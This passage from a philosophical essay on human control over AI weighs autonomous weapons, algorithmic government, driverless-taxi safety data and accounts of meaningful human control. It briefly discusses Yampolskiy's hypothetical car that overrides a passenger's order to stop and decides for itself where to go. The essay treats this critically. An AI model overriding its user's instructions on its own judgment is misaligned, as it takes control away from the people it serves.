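When nothing distinguishes the patients, however, tossing a coin would spare the doctor about as much guilt as the algorithm would. When something does distinguish them, such as a better chance of recovery, somebody has to decide how much it counts, and an algorithm only moves that decision to the people who write or approve its rules. They may find the decision easier to bear, since they never meet the patients. It might also be bad for a hospital if nobody remembers the patient who died, because a doctor who remembers is more likely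 to demand a second ventilator. But that objection is about consequences, and a hospital could deal with it by keeping good records.

Danaher's argument does not apply to Sparrow's aircraft. Bombing soldiers who are trying to surrender isn't a tragic choice, because the aircraft had an obviously better option. One can consistently welcome a responsibility gap when every option was terrible and object to it when the machine simply did wrong. In practice, though, the same machine may face both kinds of choice, and nobody can limit the gap to the tragic ones.

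### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser compare an autonomous weapon with a soldier who kills lawfully but for bad reasons. In their example, a soldier defending his country against an invasion joined the army because he hates the invaders' ethnic group and wants to kill as many of them as he legally can. He attacks only legitimate targets and obeys every rule. Many people would still think that something is wrong with what he does, and that a commander with a choice should send someone else. If they are right, the reasons behind a killing matter as well as its results. The three philosophers argue that a machine cannot act for the right reasons either.

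The comparison is imperfect because the soldier has bad reasons and the machine has none. His hatred is most of what disturbs people about him. A closer match would be a soldier who feels nothing and shoots when the rules permit it, as calmly as he would stack boxes. He is less repellent but still chilling, because killing someone ought to affect a human being and doesn't affect him. He falls short of a standard that applies to him, but it isn't clear that any such standard applies to a machine, and nobody thinks a rifle falls short by feeling nothing.

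If the machine is like a rifle, the reasons that count belong to the people who use it. A commander who sends it to stop an invasion acts for a good reason. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could answer that her reason covers only the mission, while the machine selects the individuals who die. But an officer who shells a wood doesn't select the individuals who die either, so they would have to object to him too.

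*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* replies both to them and to Sparrow, arguing that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle and that both objections presuppose something incoherent. If a weapon makes its own decisions, it is odd to deny that it has reasons or that it is responsible. If it doesn't, the decisions belong to people, who have reasons and can answer for them. Sparrow would probably reply that there is a middle ground, since he expects even very advanced machines to fall in a "grey area" between mere mechanisms and full moral agents. A chess program fits that description fairly well, since it makes moves that none of its programmers thought of, but nobody gives it moral credit for them.

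Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules. Someone who knows every rule about keeping promises still has to judge when to break a promise. On this view, a machine that runs on rules can at best imitate moral judgement. Tasioulas agrees that practical wisdom takes more than following an algorithm. But he also recounts how AI researchers found hand-written rules too rigid for most of human life and moved to machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in large amounts of data. Such programs can translate between languages, although nobody has written down complete rules for translation. So a machine might reach the same moral verdicts as a person even if nobody can write down the rules of moral judgement. To rule that out, one would have to establish the much stronger claim that no computation of any kind could reach them.

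A machine might also reach the right verdict in the wrong way. Tasioulas mentions an image-recognition program that told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture. Normally that would suggest the program will make mistakes, such as labelling a husky in snow a wolf. But if every wolf lived in snow and no husky did, the program would never be wrong, and few people would mind how it worked.

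In a court, people would mind not being given reasons. Tasioulas mentions Lex Machina, a system that predicts the outcome of American patent cases more accurately than patent lawyers do, using facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. Even if a sentencing program that worked this way always jailed the right people, it would not give them a justification, because the name of a defendant's lawyer is no reason to imprison her. The argument from reasons is therefore most convincing where giving reasons is part of the job, as it is for judges and for officials who refuse a benefit, but not for soldiers, who do not explain themselves to the people they shoot.

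The examples so far assume that there is a right verdict for the machine to match. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) argues that there isn't always one. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery without being the single best career for her. When several options are reasonable, he argues, people develop and express their characters by choosing among them, and would lose something valuable if a machine chose. His argument is convincing for careers but much less so for public decisions. He cites a finding that one American judge admitted 5% of asylum seekers and another 88%. The expression of the judges' characters would be a weak justification to offer an applicant who drew the first judge. Tasioulas accepts that public decisions require balancing the decider's autonomy against treating like cases alike.

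### Control over machines as self-control

The philosopher Sven Nyholm asks what control is worth in life generally, before turning to AI. He divides it into five dimensions:

- whether something follows a person's values, wishes or instructions
- how well the person understands it
- whether they can monitor it
- how precisely and how often they can intervene
- whether they can change it, update it or stop it

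Someone can have a lot of one kind of control and very little of another. The owner of a robot lawnmower can usually stop it at once but may have no idea how it finds its way round the garden. Control can also be more or less robust, depending on how wide a range of conditions it survives.

Nyholm thinks that self-control is often good in itself. The Stoics made it part of virtue, and Kant described it as part of a person's inner worth. People also admire a gymnast's control over her body without asking what it is useful for. Nyholm suggests that some AI systems are extensions of the people who use them. If a program pursues its user's goals and does some of the user's thinking, controlling the program is a way of controlling oneself, and losing control of it is a little like getting drunk and losing control of a car. The same could be true of a group, so that a military unit would show a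 kind of virtue by keeping firm control of its AI systems and a vice by letting them get out of control.

Even if that is right, the value of control may depend on what it is used for. Nyholm notes that Kant thought self-control was unconditionally good only in someone with a good will. A death squad is no better for keeping perfect control over its drones, and its victims would have had a better chance against a less disciplined one.

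People can also exercise self-control by giving up control. A gambler does this when he asks a casino to turn him away, even though he is arranging for other people to overrule him. A driver who speeds whenever she is late might fit her car with a limiter that she cannot switch off. Both give up some control in the short term to gain more control over how their lives go. By the same reasoning, a person who thinks hard before handing a decision to a machine has not lost self-control, but someone who drifts into relying on the machine may have. Nyholm's argument therefore gives people a stronger reason to stay in charge of what they delegate than to keep control of each decision after delegating it.

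### Machines that resemble people

Nyholm also makes the converse claim, that control over a person-like machine may be bad in itself. When Elon Musk presented the human-shaped Tesla Bot in 2021, he said that people would be able to overpower it and outrun it. This is reassuring about safety, but controlling another adult is usually wrong in itself, with slavery as the extreme case. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons, so he worries less about the robot than about what the control represents. A robot that looks and acts like a woman represents a woman, and someone who wants complete power over it is acting out something ugly. He thinks it would be worse still if the robot were a copy of a particular person and belonged to somebody else.

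Leaving such a robot uncontrolled might be dangerous, so its owner would face a dilemma. Nyholm advises against building humanlike robots without a strong reason. There may be such a reason for Kaspar, a robot that therapists use with autistic children.

A published reply to Nyholm disputes the claim. It first argues that nobody wants, or should want, complete control over a person or an AI system. A jealous man may want to decide what his partner wears and whom she meets, but he doesn't want to decide how often she blinks. People seek considerable control instead. The reply also argues that considerable control over another person is often acceptable and can even be a duty. Generals have it over soldiers, employers over employees and the leaders of research projects over their teams. Its limits depend on the role. An employer may check that an employee is doing her work properly but may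 not interfere with her religion. So it is unclear why somebody who controls a humanlike robot should resemble the jealous partner more than the reasonable employer.

Perhaps the difference is that the employee agreed to take the job and can leave it. Conscripts and small children did not agree to their position, but conscription normally ends and children grow up. A robot that its owner can reprogram, sell or scrap has no such prospects, and if it were a person, comparing its owner to an employer would be a poor excuse. The comparison is more persuasive if the robot only represents a person, because a representation of a person taking orders might just as well represent an employee. The content of the orders probably matters too. The worry does not extend to delivery vans, missiles or sentencing software, because they do not look like people.

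### Rule by algorithm

A whole society can also lose control of its own affairs. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so shape and limit what people in the system can do. This can happen without computers seizing power. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse. Warehouse workers traditionally stored similar items together, so anyone who wanted a book could go to the books. Amazon's software instead assigns each item to any shelf with room and tracks it by barcode. This is more efficient, but a book may end up next to a saucepan, and a worker cannot collect an order unless the software plans the route.

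The workers know roughly what the system is for, but they cannot follow its workings or manage without it. Danaher fears that people could end up in the same position with public decisions. He argues that a decision-making procedure is legitimate, meaning that it has the right to coerce people, only if they can take part in it and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it makes both harder. Knowing the general purpose of a system isn't enough. If software picks out a taxpayer for an audit, she should be able to examine and challenge the factors that made it pick her, rather than just be told that it finds likely tax evaders.

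Danaher thinks algorithms that allow this are possible in principle but difficult to build, for three reasons. Companies and government agencies keep many of their algorithms secret, to protect their business or to stop people from gaming them. Even programmers often cannot tell why a program that learns from data produced a particular result. And programmers build new algorithms on top of old ones, so understanding one may mean understanding dozens.

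He judges legitimacy by both results and procedures, so his concern goes beyond the mistakes that opaque systems make. If only results mattered, a court could justify abusing witnesses whenever doing so made verdicts more accurate. He also thinks that treating everyone with respect does not make a process acceptable if it clearly leads to bad decisions. He therefore takes the advantages of algorithms seriously. They can help an understaffed tax office find evasion, and they might be less biased than officials, although they can also reproduce officials' biases. A reply to him, *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, similarly finds that the threat has troubling implications for social justice but that governments still seem to have good reasons to let algorithms support their decisions.

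### Delegating without giving up self-government

People already leave many decisions to experts. Hardly any voters could explain how engineers calculate the load on a bridge or how officials test a medicine, and few feel less free because of it. If deferring to an engineer is compatible with self-government, why isn't deferring to an algorithm?

Danaher answers that deference to experts is a compromise that people should probably overcome if they can, and that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. He doubts that human review of algorithms would solve the problem, since only experts could do the reviewing and everyone else would have to trust them. He also considers giving each citizen a personal AI assistant to explain the other algorithms, but worries that people would just follow its advice.

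This answer seems to concede too much. If relying on experts already undermines self-government, modern states had lost most of theirs long before they used any software, and a few more algorithms hardly matter. *The classical key to the AI revolution* (Tasioulas, 2025) supports a better answer. It sets out a view of democracy on which experts should be "on tap, not on top". Experts inform the decision, but no unaccountable elite may filter the options before citizens consider them. The view is demanding, since these elites include central bankers and supreme court judges. But it explains why relying on engineers is harmless. Citizens can ask for a second opinion, change what they want built, or hire different engineers.

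An algorithm could be on tap in the same sense. Suppose a town uses one to allocate school places. The council chose the algorithm's aims after a long public argument, hears appeals from parents, and votes every spring on whether to keep it. Parents don't understand how it allocates places, but they didn't understand how Mr Hughes did it before, either. It's hard to see what self-government they have lost. They would lose some if Mr Hughes retired and nobody else knew how to allocate the places by hand, because the council would then have no real choice but to vote to keep the algorithm. This is what happened in the warehouse, and it is the strongest part of Danaher's case. Self-government seems to depend more on people being able to take back a decision than on their making it themselves or understanding every step.

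In a second town, residents stop voting because software predicts exactly how they would have voted, including any changes of mind after hearing each other's arguments, and puts the result into effect. They live under the laws they would have chosen. They can return to voting whenever they like, but the software correctly predicts that they won't bother. Have they lost anything?

Many people will say yes. Each resident has lost too little control over the laws to explain this answer, because one vote almost never decides anything in a town of fifty thousand people. Tasioulas offers a better explanation. He values taking part in democratic decisions partly because it affirms citizens' status as free and equal members of a community, and he complains that proposals for rule by algorithm often treat politics as a way of adding up preferences. A sceptic could answer that the software also affirms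 the residents' equality, since it counts everyone's predicted vote once. But being counted as an equal is different from acting as one. It is less certain that the difference matters a great deal, particularly as many people who can vote do not.

Tasioulas makes a related argument about work. If a government put a happiness drug in the water supply, people would feel content, but he does not think they would be living well, because a good life consists of taking part successfully in worthwhile pursuits. Many people do this mainly through their jobs, so he thinks a basic income would not make up for losing those jobs to machines unless people could find the same fulfilment in something else, such as art, friendship, play or religion. This gives people a reason to want worthwhile decisions to make, but not to keep any particular decision, and a driver who finds driving dull may be glad to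 give it up.

Tasioulas thinks human judgment is more important for some decisions than for others. In diagnosing cancer, accuracy may be all that matters, and it makes little difference whether the diagnosis comes from a doctor or a program. But he thinks people would lose something important if a robot judge sentenced criminals, even one less biased than a human judge. In his 2023 lecture, he suggests that people may have a right to live in a society that reserves enough important decisions for human beings, with each society largely free to choose which ones. Nobody could condemn a single sentencing program or weapon by appealing to such a right, because the society might have reserved enough other decisions. A society could also easily violate the right by accident, since machines take over decisions one at a time, and there may be a good case for each handover.

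## Weighing control against lives saved

In practice, machines rarely make exactly the same mistakes as people, though the assumption is useful to philosophers. If a machine does worse than the people it would replace, all three frameworks count against it. Human control conflicts with saving lives when the machine does better, because more people then die if a person stays in charge.

In an invented example, an army plans 1,000 air strikes and can use either of two systems. With the crewed system, an officer weighs the reasons for each strike before approving it, and the strikes wrongly kill 10 people. The autonomous system picks its own targets and wrongly kills 7. The army's performance standard allows at most 8 wrongful deaths per 1,000 strikes. The systems are equally good at hitting legitimate targets, and nobody disputes the figures.

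As before, control can enter the choice as a weight or an absolute limit. It can also enter as a limit that no longer applies when keeping it would lead to too many deaths. In the table, the weight and the threshold for dropping the limit are both 5 lives per 1,000 strikes.

| Test | Working | System chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 7 is within the standard of 8, and 10 is not | Autonomous |
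| Harm | 7 is fewer than 10 | Autonomous |
| Control as a weight worth 5 lives | 7 + 5 = 12, which is more than 10 | Crewed |
| Control as an absolute limit | None needed | Crewed |
| Control as a limit that yields above 5 extra deaths | 10 − 7 = 3, which is less than 5 | Crewed |

### The awkward consequences

The capability test gives the army no reason to prefer a system that wrongly kills 1 person to one that kills 8, because both pass. If the standard were 6, both systems in the example would fail, and the test would not help the army choose between them. The harm test does rank them, but it would still favour the autonomous system if that system wrongly killed 9.9 people per 1,000 strikes and nobody could ever find out why it had attacked a particular house.

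If control over the 1,000 strikes is worth *w* lives, the crewed system is better when 7 + *w* is more than 10, that is, when *w* is more than 3. A defender who sets *w* at 5 has to tell the public that three more people will wrongly die so that an officer can approve the targets. Many people will find this comparison repellent. Christian Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his evidence to a House of Lords committee, criticises "moral arithmetic" about proportionality in war because he sees no common measure for a human life and a military objective. There is no obvious common measure for a life and an officer's control either. But an army that refuses to make the comparison and sends the crews still accepts three more wrongful deaths to keep that control.

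A fixed weight per strike also gives implausible totals. If human control over 1,000 strikes is worth 5 lives, then control over a million strikes on unmanned radar stations is worth 5,000 lives. The weight would have to depend on what is at stake in each strike.

Someone who treats control as an absolute limit would choose the crewed system even if the autonomous one never killed anyone wrongly. Asaro takes this view, holding that no measure of performance could make a machine acceptable. The example raises a further problem for him because the crewed system fails the army's standard. Anyone who treats both the standard and control as absolute can use neither system, so the army would have to call off the strikes until its crews improved. That may be right when the strikes are optional, but it is hard to accept when they are the only way to stop the shelling of a town.

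A limit that yields when enough lives are at stake avoids this sort of fanaticism. Many people think about promises in a similar way: they would break one to save a life but not for a small benefit. The threshold is hard to set, however. It seems arbitrary that an army should keep its officers when doing so leads to 5 extra deaths and dismiss them when it leads to 6. The result also depends on whether the threshold is a rate or a total. A war with 100,000 strikes could lead to 300 extra deaths without reaching a threshold set as a rate. If the threshold is a total, the army has to give up control after about 1,700 strikes, even though the strikes have not changed.

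The weight and the threshold lead to the same choice in the example, but they can lead to different choices when control is partial. Suppose the army lets the machine choose targets in the 200 strikes where officers do worst, such as those at night, and keeps officers for the other 800. This mixed system wrongly kills 8 people. Giving up a fifth of the control counts as losing 1 life, so the weighted total is 9, lower than 10 for the crewed system and 12 for the autonomous one. The mixed system also meets the army's standard. Someone who insists on an officer for every strike until doing so causes more than 5 extra deaths would still have to choose the fully crewed system. Since control comes in degrees, this is a reason to prefer a weight to a threshold.

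### What the control is for

It is hard to say how many lives control is worth without knowing its purpose. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic distinguishes five purposes that people have in mind when they ask for human control:

- safety and precision, because a person may catch the machine's mistakes
- responsibility and accountability, so that someone can answer for a decision, or at least explain it
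- morality and dignity, because some acts may call for moral reasoning or for a human decider
- democratic engagement and consent, so that people can understand and challenge the systems that affect them
- institutional stability, because people may trust an institution more if humans appear to be in charge

She argues that where a person should be placed depends on the purpose of human control. If the purpose is safety, evidence alone should decide, and people belong wherever they prevent the most mistakes. If the purpose is responsibility, an institution has more freedom, and even an arbitrary assignment of control may be enough as long as it is clear. If the purpose is dignity, most accounts require a human to be the final step before a killing.

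Safety is no longer a reason for human control if the machine does better alone. The figures of 10 and 7 do not quite establish that it does, because they compare a crew with a machine acting alone, and the army could also have an officer supervise the machine. Safety would favor supervision if the supervised machine wrongly killed 5 people, but would count against it if the machine killed 9 because the officer kept overruling correct decisions. Experiments are needed to find out which outcome is more realistic.

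Supervision may still serve its other purposes even if it leads to more deaths. For example, a lower death rate does not give the victims' relatives anyone to hold responsible. But responsibility may not require an officer to approve every target. The law could apply strict liability, which makes the owner of a system responsible for the damage it does even if the owner was not at fault. The army could then use the autonomous system, cause three fewer deaths by error, and name a general as legally responsible for the other seven. It is more doubtful that the general would be morally to blame, since the general might have done nothing wrong.

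The democratic purpose fits parole better than air strikes. A prisoner can demand to know which facts a program used against him and dispute them, whereas a villager who is about to be bombed cannot. Only the attacking state's own citizens could exercise democratic control over air strikes, by voting on whether to have the weapon.

Institutional stability is the strangest of the five. Davidovic mentions that a driverless vehicle might carry a human back-up because pedestrians trust it more, even though the back-up makes no statistical difference to safety. She leaves open whether this trust is a good reason to have one. It seems a poor reason to accept extra deaths, and it depends on the public not finding out that the back-up doesn't improve safety. The reason would also disappear if people came to trust the machine.

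So in the invented example, only one of the five purposes, dignity, clearly requires the crewed system and its three extra deaths. People who accept those deaths for the sake of "control" in general may be able to get what they want with fewer deaths. Davidovic has since made a similar complaint about policy. PRIO (2025), the Norwegian institute where she works, summarises her as arguing that most proposals for AI in warfare rely on vague calls for control or judgement, when they should specify the purpose, type and target of human involvement.

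### Noticing when a machine is out of its depth

The autonomous system's 7 deaths per 1,000 strikes is an average, and a system with a good average may do very badly in places unlike those where its developers tested it. If people can recognise when a place is different in this way, they have a reason to keep some control even over a machine that usually does better than they do.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues against the view that people should let a more reliable system's verdict replace their own reasoning altogether. Supporters of that view argue that if a program is right more often than a doctor, a doctor who mixes her own opinion with the program's will tend to reach a less accurate answer than the program gave. Lange replies that the program may have missed something the doctor knows, and that its general success can make her assume it has already taken her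 evidence into account. A human colleague might also hesitate or give a bad argument, which would warn her that something was wrong, but many programs give no such warning.

He proposes that people should defer to a reliable system by default but withhold or reconsider their trust in four situations:

1. The question is outside the area where someone has validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
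3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

In the army's case, suppose that 50 of the 1,000 strikes take place in towns on market day, where nobody has tested the autonomous system, and that it wrongly kills 4 of its 7 victims there. If an officer takes over those 50 strikes and wrongly kills 1 person, the total falls from 7 to 4. This gain depends on her leaving the other strikes to the system. If she also took over 500 of them and made mistakes as often as the crews do, about 3 more people would die and the gain would disappear. Lange's argument therefore supports control by people who can tell when to use it, but not by an officer who overrules the machine on a hunch.

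Lange presents this as a case for human control that does not depend on moral or political values. Because it rests on accuracy, it is a more careful version of the safety argument, and it would weaken if machines became better than people at recognising their own limits. He thinks few current systems are reliable enough, and open enough to checking, to earn the default trust he describes, although some medical imaging programs come close.

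A radiologist who accepts the program's answer every day for ten years may also lose the ability to tell when it is wrong. Lange expects his approach to slow this loss of skill, because experts have to stay alert for the four situations. But if those situations are rare, experts may struggle to stay alert. A hospital might then have to let its radiologists read some scans unaided, even if they are less accurate, so that they can still do it when the program fails.

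### Fewer deaths or better redress

The philosopher Linda Eggert writes about "autonomised harming", in which an algorithm decides whether to harm someone and whom to harm. She thinks righting wrongs has moral value in itself, so it is better if victims can get redress from a responsible person. That is a reason not to let machines make harmful decisions, but it may conflict with reducing harm. If machines would cause fewer deaths but nobody would be responsible for them, people would have to decide whether being able to punish someone and make them pay compensation justifies the additional deaths.

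Separating compensation from punishment removes part of the conflict. Punishment requires someone who is to blame, but compensation can be owed on other grounds. Eggert mentions several, such as having caused the harm, belonging to the community that caused it, or having benefited. If a murderer dies before trial, his victim's family may still have a claim to compensation. An army could likewise pay the families of all seven people whom the autonomous system wrongly killed. The families would still not receive an apology from whoever made the decision, or see that person punished if there had been a crime.

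Eggert thinks it would be "fetishistic" to accept more deaths so that someone is responsible for them. Doing so would treat people as a means to ensuring accountability. It would also get the priorities backwards, since redress matters because people's rights matter, and it is better to respect those rights than to redress their violation. If the two systems killed the same number of people, the chance of redress could be the deciding factor. Eggert does not say how much it should count when the numbers differ, and suspects that this varies from case to case.

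That seems right, and it counts against basing an absolute limit on responsibility. Sparrow could reply that killing in war is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for it. But this condition would do very little for the crewed system's ten victims, particularly since most mistaken strikes are not crimes and nobody goes to prison for them.

A count of deaths also leaves out who dies. The machine wrongly kills seven people where the officers would have killed ten, but the seven include some whom the officers would not have killed. Eggert makes this point about traffic, where driverless cars may save people from drunk or tired drivers but kill others who would have got home safely. Someone in the second group could complain that a human driver would have missed him. The complaint is real but not decisive, because each person the cars save could have made the opposite complaint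 if the cars had been kept off the road. The same is true of a new road layout, which changes both who dies and how many.

Redress also depends on explanation. Eggert imagines a weapon that destroys an arms factory and kills civilians nearby. The attack may have been justified if the weapon aimed at the factory and its targeting allowed for the deaths as a proportionate side effect, but the deaths were wrong if it malfunctioned and hit the factory by luck. Unless somebody can find out why the machine attacked, the army cannot tell which happened or whether the figure of 7 wrongful deaths is correct. People therefore need control, in the sense of understanding the system, before they can use the harm test properly.

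Eggert also argues that people owe it to one another to entrust moral decisions only to agents that can want to do the right thing. She compares delegating such a decision to a machine to appointing a psychopath as a criminal judge. The comparison is persuasive if the psychopath is only as accurate as an ordinary judge, but less persuasive if he would jail three fewer innocent people in every thousand, because innocent defendants might well prefer him.

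### Human failings as a benchmark

The harm test makes the autonomous system look good partly because it compares the system with crews who wrongly kill 10 people. Enemark objects that this takes human frailty as the benchmark and ignores how much people might improve. If soldiers' conduct got worse, the same reasoning would tolerate worse machines. If the crews in the example wrongly killed 20 people instead of 10, an autonomous system that wrongly killed 15 would look like progress.

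A supporter of the harm test can answer that if those were the only two options, 15 deaths would still be better than 20. That is correct, but armies partly choose their options. The money for an autonomous system might instead buy better training, or longer surveillance before each strike, and bring the crews' figure down to 6. Enemark is best understood as demanding that the machine be compared with the best available human alternative. The army's fixed standard of 8 also gives some protection, because it does not change when soldiers behave badly.

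Eggert gives a related reason for holding machines to a higher standard. A frightened soldier who shoots a civilian by mistake may have an excuse, since he had little time or information and feared for his life. The excuse makes him less blameworthy but does not make the shooting permissible. A machine has no such excuse, so she argues it would be wrong to build one that is allowed to do whatever people would excuse a soldier for doing.

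Enemark also suggests that a weapon that does less harm per incident could do more harm overall, by speeding up attacks and counter-attacks until nobody can follow them and the conflict escalates. Even without escalation, an army might carry out more strikes because they had become easier. If it used the autonomous system for 1,500 strikes instead of 1,000, it would wrongly kill about 10.5 people, slightly more than the crews did. This is a good argument for some kind of control over when the weapon is used, but it is an argument about harm, so someone focused on harm would accept it if they looked beyond the individual strike.

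### Driverless taxis

Nobody has published real figures like the invented ones for a weapon, but there are some for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison. It covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025, and compares the crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving an injury, an airbag or a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where crashes with a reported injury were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo.

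Waymo describes the study as its own analysis and puts the overall reduction in injury crashes at 79%, according to Claims Journal's *Waymos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The company also supplied the mileage, although the crash data come from reports that federal regulators require. The study covers 56.7 million miles, too few to compare deaths on their own, so it is about injuries and crashes more than lives saved.

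*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a newer and more independent study, but it has not been peer reviewed. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. A direct comparison would have been unfair to Waymo, because driverless-car companies had to report even trivial bumps, while human drivers often fail to report real crashes. The researchers therefore read 736 crash descriptions from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, answering "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers.

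IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for humans, though the sample was small. Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is also a matter of opinion. This study also relies on Waymo's mileage data, and it excludes motorways because the company's driverless cars did not use them during the study period. Still, two groups using different methods found large reductions, and it would be surprising if both were wrong about the direction.

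In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. It had 6 of the 14 skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Neither result applies to driverless cars in general.

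An objection similar to Enemark's, that human drivers set too low a standard, appears in the headline of Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). The head of an association of American road-safety officials takes the opposite view in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, complaining that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record. A stricter test is to compare Waymo with newer cars that have modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes such a comparison, based on insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, an advantage only slightly smaller than the one it had over drivers in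 general.

### What a defender of control should say about taxis

A defender of control should concede that replacing Waymo's software with human drivers would probably cause more injuries on the streets where it now operates. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, compared with about 200 expected at the human rate. Anyone who wants a person driving each taxi for the sake of control has to think that control is worth about 136 extra crashes over that distance. A person supervising the software might be safer than either the software or a human driver alone, but IIHS warns that supervising partly automated cars is monotonous and that attention fades.

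The argument from respect gives little support to keeping human drivers. A tired driver who hits a pedestrian did not weigh what the collision would mean for the pedestrian, so the pedestrian loses no consideration if software drives instead. Most crashes involve no decision about anyone. People do have to decide on rules for rare emergencies, such as how far a car may protect its passengers at the expense of people outside it, but they can set those rules without driving. Eggert thinks that individuals may give their own lives some priority, while a state has to count its citizens equally, so it matters whether owners, manufacturers or governments write the rules.

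People can also keep control of the fleet, though at present they do this rather badly. American companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that comparisons with human drivers are therefore confined to operators that choose to publish. IIHS considers the present system too weak for continuous monitoring as fleets grow. A regulator that cannot tell how often a company's cars crash has very little control over them, whatever its legal powers. A defender of control should demand that companies report mileage and that regulators have the power to suspend a fleet. Neither measure need lead to more deaths, and people who care only about harm have good reason to want both.

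Using the power to stop a fleet can do harm. Teoh and colleagues mention two crashes, an Uber crash in 2018 and a Cruise crash, that were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. If a town banned Waymo after one terrible crash, more people might be hurt. A defender of democratic control can say that the town has a right to make this decision, but that right doesn't give it a reason to choose human drivers. The people hurt by a mistaken ban would include cyclists and children who had no vote.

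### Stopping on the motorway

More control for the passenger can also make a car more dangerous. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a person in a driverless car who says "Please stop the car!" He describes four ways in which the car might respond, each of which he counts as a type of control:

- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
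- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order and stops at a gym, because it has worked out that the passenger would benefit from exercise.

The passenger's orders matter less with each step down the list. At the bottom, the passenger may be perfectly safe but has little or no say in the trip. Yampolskiy concludes that people can hand control to an AI or keep it themselves, but "neither option provides control and safety".

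His conclusion concerns machines far more intelligent than people, and the car example gives it only limited support. In the car, implicit control looks like a good compromise. The car still stops when the passenger asks, perhaps half a minute later, without being hit from behind. The passenger loses only the power to stop immediately, which he almost never has reason to want. But he might have seen smoke coming from under the seat, or a motorcyclist caught beneath the car, and then a half-minute delay could be fatal. This is Lange's fourth situation, in which a person has noticed evidence that the machine missed. A sensible design would let the passenger insist on an immediate stop in an emergency, even though some passengers will insist for bad reasons.

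The car that refuses a passenger's order to stop in the fast lane is also subject to human control. Legislators made it illegal to stop there, engineers built the car to obey the law, and other drivers rely on both. If the car followed every order the passenger gave, he would gain control at the expense of all these people.

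## What counts as human control

A critic may suspect that if a car that ignores its passenger can still be under human control, anything can. An army can count wrongful deaths and test whether a weapon meets a performance standard, but it cannot give any weight to control until someone explains how to tell when people have it. Critics who doubt that anyone can explain this conclude that control is a slogan and cannot serve as a value.

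Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, attribute the success of the phrase "meaningful human control" partly to its "constructive ambiguity", which may help bridge the gap between governments that disagree about autonomous weapons. The phrase also lets those governments discuss what control people should have over any weapon without having to agree on which weapons are autonomous. But an engineer can't build a machine to an ambiguous requirement, and a court would struggle to apply one.

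### Article 36's two premises

Article 36, the campaign group behind the phrase, started from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates that they should, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have substantive control.

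These premises exclude no control and the mere appearance of control, but most hard cases fall between these and full control. An air-defence officer might have twenty seconds, a blurred image and a computer that is usually right. She is partly aware of what she is doing, and the premises do not settle whether that is enough. Article 36 has also asked for rules requiring users to control where a weapon operates, for how long, and what it may target. This requirement is more definite, but it does not specify how small the area or how short the time should be.

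Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain why a person who presses the button may still lack control. She may be able to influence some parts of the process but not the most morally important ones, or she may have too little information or too few options. Even if her action affects the outcome, she may be unable to respond properly in the circumstances, or may not understand what the machine can and can't do. They set out to replace this list of failures with a positive account of what control requires.

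### Guidance control

One account of human control comes from the philosophy of free will, which studies when people control their own actions. Some philosophers think responsibility depends on a special human power to escape the ordinary causes of behaviour. Anyone who holds that view may conclude that responsibility disappears whenever a machine takes over a decision. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, provided the causes are of the right kind. On this view, a person could be responsible for what they do through a machine.

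Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a compatibilist theory from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue that a responsible person has "guidance control" over what she does. Guidance control has two conditions. The first is that the process producing her action responds to reasons, meaning that in a wide enough range of situations it would lead her to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. A man with severe agoraphobia may see someone in the street whom he could easily save, and know that he should go out, but stay indoors. He lacks guidance control because his fear would keep him inside despite almost any reason to leave.

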